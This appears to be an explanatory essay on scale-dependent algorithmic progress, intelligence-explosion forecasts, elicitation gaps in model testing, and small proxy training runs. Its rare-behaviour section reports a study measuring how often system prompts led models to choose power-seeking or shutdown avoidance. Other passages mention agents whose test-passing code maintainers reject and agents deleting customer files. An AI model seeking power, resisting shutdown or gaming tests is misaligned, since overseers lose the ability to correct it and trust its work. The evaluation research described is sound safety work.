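According to an essay published by Epoch AI, an earlier version of this work extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The result is very sensitive to the fitted slopes. When Gundlach's team changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The team had estimated the total at 6,930 in an earlier version, about twice the current figure. They also acknowledge that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better-tuned ones might narrow the gap.

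These uncertainties affect the size of the total gain more than the share that came from each change. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, on a log scale, throughout that range of exponents. A bigger uncertainty is whether the straight lines continue beyond 29 million parameters, since a difference in slope measured on tiny models could shrink or grow in large ones.

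The study may have missed a third change of this kind. It assigns mixture-of-experts models a constant twofold gain, based on earlier research. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two other studies in which the gain rises with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both imply that a small trial would undervalue the design.

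Other methods lose value with scale. Filtering, which removes low-quality text from the training data, helps when compute is scarce, but a developer with enough compute does best without it, according to research cited in the Forethought article. The Epoch AI essay reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. A developer who knows only that gains change with scale cannot tell whether a particular small experiment understates or overstates a method's value at large scale.

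### Changes that hurt a small model

Before Gundlach's study, a team at the University of Chicago had already proposed that some inventions pay off mainly at scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided inventions into "compute-dependent" ones, whose main benefits need a lot of compute, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. They tested five of them on small versions of GPT-2, at two sizes:

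| Change | Their category | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three combined | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

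With sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. The smaller model needed roughly twice as much compute with this method, while the larger one needed nearly the same compute as the baseline. The measured gain for the larger model may even be too low, because its loss was 3.42 with sparse attention and 3.54 without it. Under the study's definition, a method that gets below the baseline's final loss in the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1.

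The "independent" changes became less valuable as the model grew, and their combined gain fell by almost half. A pilot at 50 million parameters would therefore have understated the value of the first two changes and overstated the value of the last two. The experiment used only two sizes, one about twice as large as the other, so it can't show whether either trend continues.

Another reason multi-query attention is a doubtful example is that it was designed to make finished models run more efficiently. While generating text, a transformer stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token, normally a separate set for each attention head. With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set, so a model with 16 heads needs only a sixteenth of this memory. In the 2019 paper that introduced the method, the time to generate each token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a twelvefold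 speedup, while training took about as long as before. Sanderson and colleagues report this speedup, but their own experiments tested only training. They found that the method made training less efficient in a very small model, which does not show that a small trial would have missed its main benefit.

Sanderson's team took their highest estimates, a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, from published results on larger models. Each result compares two designs at roughly one scale, so it shows that the invention was valuable at that scale but not that its value had grown with scale. Gundlach's experiments test directly whether the transformer's value grows with scale.

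### Could small experiments have found the big advances anyway?

Josephson (2025), a member of the Chicago team, used this research in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* to argue that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them.

The history of the transformer is hard to reconcile with this. By Sanderson's own figures, the original base model was trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than today's largest runs, yet it matched a rival trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its inventors could therefore see a more than 20-fold gain in compute efficiency at a scale that is now tiny. Gundlach and colleagues found a clear advantage even at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A researcher running a small trial in their setup would have correctly chosen the transformer over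 the LSTM and misjudged only how much its advantage would grow with scale. The result may differ by field, since Sanderson and colleagues cite research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales.

Critics of the Chicago study also argue that researchers can discover a gain in a pilot even if it is small there, as long as it changes predictably with model size. A developer can train two methods at several sizes each and compare the slopes. Gundlach's study detected the transformer's steeper slope this way with models of up to 29 million parameters, and its final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. For multi-query attention, developers could calculate the memory saving from the number of heads without running an experiment.

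But Gundlach's team already knew which invention to test. A researcher with a hundred new ideas would have to fit a curve for each one, including many that look useless at first, and small errors in the slopes would produce very different forecasts. Famous inventions may also be easier to spot than most, because a large gain stands out even in a noisy experiment. Small trials' success in finding the transformer therefore doesn't show how many smaller improvements they miss.

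Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raised a similar objection. Josephson replied that leading companies now run "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Such experiments may be large enough to reveal a growing advantage without a full-size run. The revised version of *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concedes more, accepting that researchers often first identify compute-dependent inventions in small experiments and defining these inventions by where their main benefits appear. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns how much compute it takes to confirm that an idea will work at scale.

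### What this means for AI that improves AI

The answer also affects forecasts of what will happen if AI systems take over AI research. Those systems might find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and these would find further improvements. If progress keeps accelerating without more computing hardware, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion.

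Many models of this process depend on a number called r, which measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total research effort doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. Above 1, each round of improvement pays for a larger one, and progress accelerates. Below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the research workforce grows, and progress slows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

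r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Scale-dependence can inflate the numerator of this fraction. Davidson illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, using made-up numbers. In his example, the design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. Researchers discover it when training runs are still fairly small, and companies then increase their compute a thousandfold. A forecaster looking back would credit research with a fourfold improvement, even though much of it came from the extra compute. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would not get that part of the gain.

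A single old invention can look like continuing progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 simply because models got larger, some measurement methods would record a tenfold algorithmic improvement although nobody had invented anything in that period. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when they compare it with LSTMs, but not at all when they compare it with ordinary transformers.

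The Forethought article estimates the size of this effect from an earlier version of Gundlach's numbers. With compute growing as it actually did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to the transformer. On these figures, efficiency grew about half as fast at fixed compute, which would also halve r.

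### Davidson's case that the effect is small

Davidson agrees that scale-dependence counts against an intelligence explosion, but thinks it affects AI companies' own measurements much less. He guesses that a company compares its new algorithms with those from a few months or a year earlier, and that its training compute grows only a few-fold in that time.

In his second example, also with invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of 3.3. To simulate fixed compute, it should instead ask how well the 2026 algorithms would do with only 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson supposes that the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that, a gain of 2.5. The last two rows of this table add equally invented growth rates for research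 inputs, to show how the correction changes r:

| | Usual comparison | With compute held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute the 2025 algorithms would need | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| r if research inputs doubled | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| r if research inputs grew 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The correction lowers r by about a quarter. With it, the model would still predict an intelligence explosion if inputs had doubled, but no longer if they had grown 2.7-fold. Even a modest bias can therefore matter when the estimate of r is close to 1.

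The bias also depends on how quickly the gain rises with compute. In Davidson's example, tripling the compute raises the gain by a third. If the slopes of the 2025 and 2026 algorithms differed as much as those of the LSTM and the transformer, tripling the compute would raise the gain by about half. The corrected gain would then be 2.2, and r would fall by about 35%. This is probably a pessimistic case, because a single year rarely brings a change as large as the transformer.

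Davidson's argument is strongest for estimates of r that use a company's recent internal measurements. Public estimates often rely on models published over decades in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, and the larger correction in the Forethought article is more relevant to those. His calculation also takes the 2026 algorithms as given. It corrects for how much they would help with less compute, but not for whether researchers limited to the experiments of 2025 would have found them.

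If new ideas show their value only in larger experiments, AI researchers with fixed compute could run out of ideas they can test. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, raises this problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Very capable AI researchers might partly overcome it by choosing ideas more carefully or fitting better scaling curves. Forethought also notes a reason progress could be faster. If every level of compute makes new algorithms discoverable, an intelligence explosion that begins after a large expansion of computing could find improvements that nobody can test today, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide to its pace.

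The Epoch AI essay concludes that the compute bottleneck makes an intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule it out. One reason to doubt the bottleneck is that much recent progress seems to have come from better training data. Models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and algorithms whose benefits depend on scale do not explain this well. Better data might keep improving models at a fixed scale.

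Most of this evidence concerns the compute needed to train models, which may matter less here than the compute needed to run them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which continued AI progress requires AI systems both to do more kinds of research task and to do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they can already do. The second requirement depends on the compute needed to run models, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. By this measure, multi-query attention would be a considerable advance, even though its gain was below 1 in the Chicago team's training experiments.

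An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one would occur, more than all the other inputs combined. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the figures needed to correct for scale, including how well each year's algorithms perform with the previous year's compute. In his example, measuring this directly would take one extra training run, costing a third as much as the new model's. A company that had already fitted a scaling curve to its pilots could estimate it without more training.

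## What can a small test miss once a model has many users and more computing time?

Evaluators can underestimate a model even when they test the exact version the public will get. Before release, a team might run a few thousand queries, allow one attempt at each problem, and stop each attempt after a fixed number of tokens. After release, millions of people use the model, and some of them try the same problem hundreds of times, pay for much more computing time, or connect the model to better software.

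A small test can miss things a model can already do, even if the model has no emergent abilities. The model may do something only once in 100,000 queries, or it may be able to finish a task that takes longer than the test allowed. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation", and the shortfall between a test score and that best performance the "elicitation gap".

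### Behaviours too rare for the test

The arithmetic is the same as for training runs that only occasionally succeed. If a behaviour has the same small probability p on every query, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives:

| Queries | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
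| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A test of 1,000 queries can rule out only fairly common behaviours. If a model showed a behaviour in 0.3% of queries, a test of that size would still miss it about 5% of the time, and the behaviour would appear about 3,000 times in a million queries. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 300,000 queries without seeing the behaviour once.

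The formula also assumes that all queries are equally risky, which is rarely true. An average rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every query has that chance of producing the behaviour, or that one query in 100,000 produces it every time and the rest never do. Testers can find the behaviour by asking the same 1,000 queries hundreds of times each if the risk is spread evenly, but they need new queries if it is concentrated in a few they haven't tried.

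### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast rare behaviours from a test in which none of them appeared. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. An ordinary test draws one answer per query and records only whether it was harmful. It would probably not distinguish a query that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries from one that gets it once in a billion, although the first is far riskier. Testers can estimate this probability by drawing many answers. For one specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each token.

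The more queries people send, the higher the elicitation probability of the riskiest one is likely to be. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. A straight line through these ten points, extended further, gives the score to expect from the top query in 10,000 or 100,000. In terms of probability, the line means that

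−ln(highest p among n queries) = K × n^(−k)

where K and k come from the fit. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates has the same form, with training compute in place of the number of queries. With invented constants, a forecast might look like this:

| Queries | −ln(highest p) | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.6% |
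| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.6% |

There is a mathematical reason to expect a straight line. Just as averages of many random numbers tend towards a bell curve, the largest of many random numbers tends towards one of three shapes, for a wide range of starting distributions. If that shape is the Gumbel distribution, each equal step up in score makes a query rarer by the same factor, which produces a straight line on this plot. The case for Gumbel over the other two is weaker because it rests on an analogy with scaling laws, so the main evidence for the method is how well its forecasts turned out.

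In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team then measured how likely two Claude models from 2024, and their base models, were to give a particular harmful answer. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, with tests as small as 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more, but the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

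Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers. The worst-query forecasts, which are based on the ten highest scores, were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. Testing more queries clearly improved the worst-query forecasts but barely improved the simpler method, which suggests that scores on typical queries are little help in predicting the riskiest ones.

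In the same experiments, the chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries could also be high, even when no single query was likely to produce one.

The team also tried the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. It generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for a particular job, and tested whether any of them made the model choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But when no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the simpler one. The method's advantage was smaller in these cases, where developers would most need a forecast. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently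 when it is free to decide what to do.

These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Popular models answer billions of queries, but Jones and colleagues could not check forecasts at that scale because generating that many answers would cost too much.

### More computing time per task

Other tests miss abilities because they stop the model too soon. Evaluators now often test models as agents, which work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. To limit the cost, they set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one attempt.

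The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security firm Irregular to study how the token budget affects performance on hacking exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that older models usually stopped improving early, while those released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

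Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts them off first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent typically uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions on a week of work. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

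The token budget also changes how fast the field seems to be moving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI has still kept the 2.5-million cap for some comparisons, since without it the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. A small budget can therefore be sensible for comparing models even though it is a poor way to measure what the best of them can do.

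To see whether the effect extends beyond hacking, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks. The last column of this table divides each gain by the size of the budget increase:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
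|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

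For each tenfold increase in the token budget, scores on TerminalBench rose almost as much as scores on FrontierMath. TerminalBench's total gain looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the larger one. On HealthBench, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The gains on TerminalBench and FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems.

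On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer models. An evaluator who sets the budget at the point where an older model levelled off may therefore stop a newer model while it is still improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more reliably. Newer models also used fewer tokens on some benchmarks, but this improvement was less consistent.

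### Repeated attempts and better tools

A user can also spend extra computing time on several separate attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues used all 5 million tokens on a single attempt at Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved 42% of the questions on average. When they split the same budget into ten attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, the average rose to 61%. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse because each attempt was too short.

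The benefit of many attempts is easy to overestimate. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, quotes results for AlphaCode, an early programming model from DeepMind. AlphaCode solved almost nothing at the first attempt, over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. If every problem had been equally hard, a success rate of 15% after 1,000 attempts would have implied about 80% after 10,000. The much slower rise shows that AlphaCode could solve a few problems with enough attempts, while most were far too hard for it. A small test can therefore miss successes on some problems, but those successes don't imply a general ability to solve the rest.

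Evidence about better tools is more mixed. An agent depends on a scaffold, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer time horizon with Claude Code in about half of statistical resamples (50.7%), while GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

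METR's result shows that an evaluator with a decent scaffold may gain little by switching to a more elaborate one. It does not show that tools make no difference, because the models could run commands and see the results in every scaffold METR tried. METR's tests also ran without human input, whereas developers built Claude Code and Codex mainly for people who check in on the work. Both models METR tested are now about a year old, and AISI's results suggest that their successors may gain more from a larger budget.

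### What a low score on a small budget means

If a model's score is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. To check, evaluators can compare the score at half the budget with the score at the full budget. For example, a rise from 40% to 43% over the last doubling is a rate of about ten percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten that AISI tested on hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million.

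AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. If each doubling adds the same amount, the score would already be above 10% at 4 million, so even a modest increase in the budget would show that the budget was limiting the score. A score of zero is harder to interpret, because the model would also score zero at half the budget, whether it is close to solving its first task or nowhere near. Partial credit can help here too. AISI divides its longest simulated attack into 32 steps, so it can see how far a model got before its tokens ran out.

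A single run with a larger budget is often affordable. In AISI's hacking exercises, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from repeating many tasks many times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method that stops testing a question once its result is precise enough. In nine trials, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when the success rate is close to zero, because rare successes could matter a great deal there.

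However, more computing time does not always reveal a hidden ability. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that time horizons eventually stop growing as spending rises in METR's data for GPT-5 and other agents, while human workers keep completing longer tasks. Cunningham (2026), an economist at METR, argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. If so, an evaluator who has already spent as much as a human worker would cost will seldom find much more ability by spending more.

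AISI's results do not contradict this, since a model's time horizon can increase sevenfold and still plateau. They show that the plateau often comes at larger budgets than evaluators have used. More tokens help most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

Extra computing time can make up for part of a difference in training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much compute when the model is used to keep the same performance. A developer could therefore give a pilot model more time per problem to get some idea of what a larger one would do. But the models' scores in that analysis eventually levelled off, and models with more training scored higher at every compute budget.

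### When extra queries and attempts don't help

Rare-event forecasts assume that test queries resemble those that people will later send. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source, so they tested only the effect of having more queries. Real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails, and ordinary users find uses that the testers didn't anticipate. If these new queries are riskier, a forecast will be too low even if it fits the test well. A limited trial with real users, or a staged release, would give a more representative sample, but the sample can become outdated as people learn what the model can do.

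Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right, further tries raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points, compared with 9 without that feedback. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user, because a question counted as solved if any answer was right, and a user would not know which answer to trust. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

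Taking a vote among a model's answers does not always select the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. METR's review quotes research by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in attempts. But where no program could check the answers, methods for choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

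Mathematics is a favourable case because experts or a computer can check a model's proof. After one of its models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on the problem with different amounts of computing time. Even a low success rate is valuable for such a problem, since one correct proof is enough.

In other fields, an automatic check can make success look more common than it is. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. METR researcher Joel Becker (joelbkr) notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that maintainers also reject a good share of human-written changes, so part of this gap comes from strict reviewers.

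A rare accident can do harm without any such check. If an agent deletes a customer's files once in 100,000 tasks, the customer loses them even if nobody was looking for that behaviour.

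## Can small training runs pick the better design or dataset?

A developer choosing between two designs only needs to know which will do better at full size. This is easier than predicting their scores, because an error that affects both designs equally leaves their order unchanged. Researchers call a small model trained for this purpose a proxy model. They measure success by decision accuracy, the share of pairs that the small models rank in the same order as the full-size models.

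Suppose a developer trains a small and a large model on each of four datasets and gets these invented scores:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 51% |
| B | 33% | 54% |
| C | 30% | 47% |
| D | 28% | 45% |

The small models' scores are 17 to 21 points too low as forecasts, but they rank five of the six pairs of datasets correctly. That is a decision accuracy of 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The one error is ranking A above B. Because these are the two best datasets, the developer picks A and loses three points. Confusing C with D would have lowered decision accuracy just as much, but it would not have changed which dataset the developer picked.

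### Badly tuned small models hide the trend

Before training, a developer chooses settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. A better design can perform worse than an inferior one if its settings are poorly chosen. In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, reported that this problem is much worse in small models. They trained thousands of models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, choosing the settings at random. They then fitted scaling laws to the best models of up to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions against larger models.

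With only 4 configurations (combinations of settings) per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the bad configurations added too much noise for a reliable fit. A law appeared at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256 configurations per size. An earlier survey found that scaling laws based on models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie's team think this was mainly because of too little tuning.

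The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries four random configurations, the chance that at least one is that good is 73% at the larger size and 28% at the smaller. Reaching 73% at the smaller size takes 16 configurations. If a developer tries the same few settings at every size, the small models tend to look worse than they should. A new design can then fail a small-scale test just because its best settings differ from the old design's.

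A thorough search is practical at these sizes. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

### A test case: where to put the normalisation step

Lourie's team tried their approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether a transformer should normalise the numbers inside the network before or after each layer. The original transformer of 2017 did it after. Other researchers switched to normalising before the layer in 2018, but a 2019 study still found the original placement better for translation with plentiful data. Developers now normalise before the layer.

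The team trained 1,151 models that normalise after the layer and 384 that normalise before it, with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. By their own cost ratios, all of this took less compute than five billion-parameter runs. They made four checks:

1. *Have we tuned thoroughly enough?* Close to the best possible loss, the results of a random search should follow a known statistical curve. If they don't, the search has probably missed the best settings. The models that normalise before the layer followed the curve readily. Among the others, only the very best runs did, a sign that the older design is harder to tune.
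2. *Will scaling up be easy?* Good configurations should become more common as models grow. They clearly did for normalisation before the layer. For the older design the improvement was slight, and many runs still clustered around a worse loss.
3. *Does loss still track ability?* The team plotted accuracy on a few easy tests against pretraining loss, and both designs fell on the same trend.
4. *Does a scaling law appear?* They fitted a law to the two smaller sizes and tested it on the largest. It worked very well for normalisation before the layer and reasonably well for the older design.

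At the sizes tested, normalising before the layer performed better than the older design, which normalises after it. For much larger models, the predicted winner depended on how the team fitted the curves. The curves predicted that the older design would eventually overtake if each design had its own value of E, the loss that would remain however large the model became, but that it would never catch up if both designs had the same E.

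Small runs can't settle which assumption is right. As models grow, every term of a scaling law except the constant E shrinks towards zero, so comparing two designs far beyond the measured sizes mostly means comparing their estimated values of E. The team fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size, and the fits agreed near the data but gave very different values of E. They therefore gave more weight to results at the sizes they had measured and to how easily each design could be tuned, and chose normalisation before the layer.

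That matches current practice, but the researchers knew the right answer when they designed the test. Small runs were also likely to succeed here, since Gundlach's team had found a clear gain from the same change even in a tiny model. A design that becomes better than the alternative only at a much larger size could produce the same ambiguous curves, and researchers using the same reasoning would reject it.

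### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Developers compare the designs by loss, because models this small can't do most of the tasks developers care about. They assume that two models with the same training data and the same loss will have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities are. A design that reaches each loss with less compute would then also reach each ability with less compute. If the assumption is right, developers can choose the better design without predicting when any ability will emerge.

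The main evidence comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who analysed more than 6,000 saved models. They changed one part of the training at a time and looked at whether the relationship between loss on general text and loss on test answers changed too. Model size, learning rate and the length of text a model reads at once had almost no effect. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a very different kind of network, made only a small difference. Replacing the training text made a large one. These are their results for models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens:

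| Training text | Network | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models trained on web pages had the same loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages did far better on the test answers. Someone choosing a dataset by loss on general text would have picked The Pile, because the models trained on it had the lowest loss, but those models did much worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu models.

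When trained on the same data, the two networks performed similarly. On FineWeb-Edu, Mamba did better on the test answers by 0.16, although its loss on general text was slightly higher. The tests measured only the probability of the correct answer, which can rise before a model gets more questions right.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds some support from accuracy measurements. Its runs covered several model sizes and several strategies for expanding a limited dataset. Their average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve when plotted against loss, though averaging can hide differences on individual tests.

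### Designs for which loss is a poor guide

Mixture-of-experts models are an important exception. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many such models on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss and improved scores on a trivia test, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose and then fell. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token were better at mathematical reasoning. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computing time per problem removed the difference.

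The amount of text per parameter may explain part of this. Adding experts increases the number of parameters, so a fixed dataset provides fewer tokens per parameter. Nakamura's team found that reasoning was best at about 20 tokens per parameter, while recall of facts kept improving as they added parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem. Loss predicted results on most kinds of task regardless of how many experts were inactive, but models with more inactive experts did worse on reading comprehension than their loss predicted. The paper suggests this gap might shrink with larger training budgets.

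The third check by Lourie's team could easily miss such a failure, because it requires tests on which tiny models score above chance, such as simple science questions. Nakamura's models diverged on mathematics, which tiny models can't do.

Loss can also mislead when developers plan to train the model further. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. They then fine-tuned each model on six reasoning tasks and compared the results:

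| Model | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, a developer who chose the setting by pretraining loss would have set it too low. Because the data and the design were the same within each row, this is direct evidence against relying on loss alone. A developer can avoid the mistake by fine-tuning the pilot models before comparing them, which takes little compute compared with pretraining.

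### Choosing between datasets

Loss on general text is not a fair way to compare models trained on different data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that open models could get different test scores even when they had the same loss on the text of the tests. Lourie's team conclude that their approach is suitable for comparing designs but probably not datasets.

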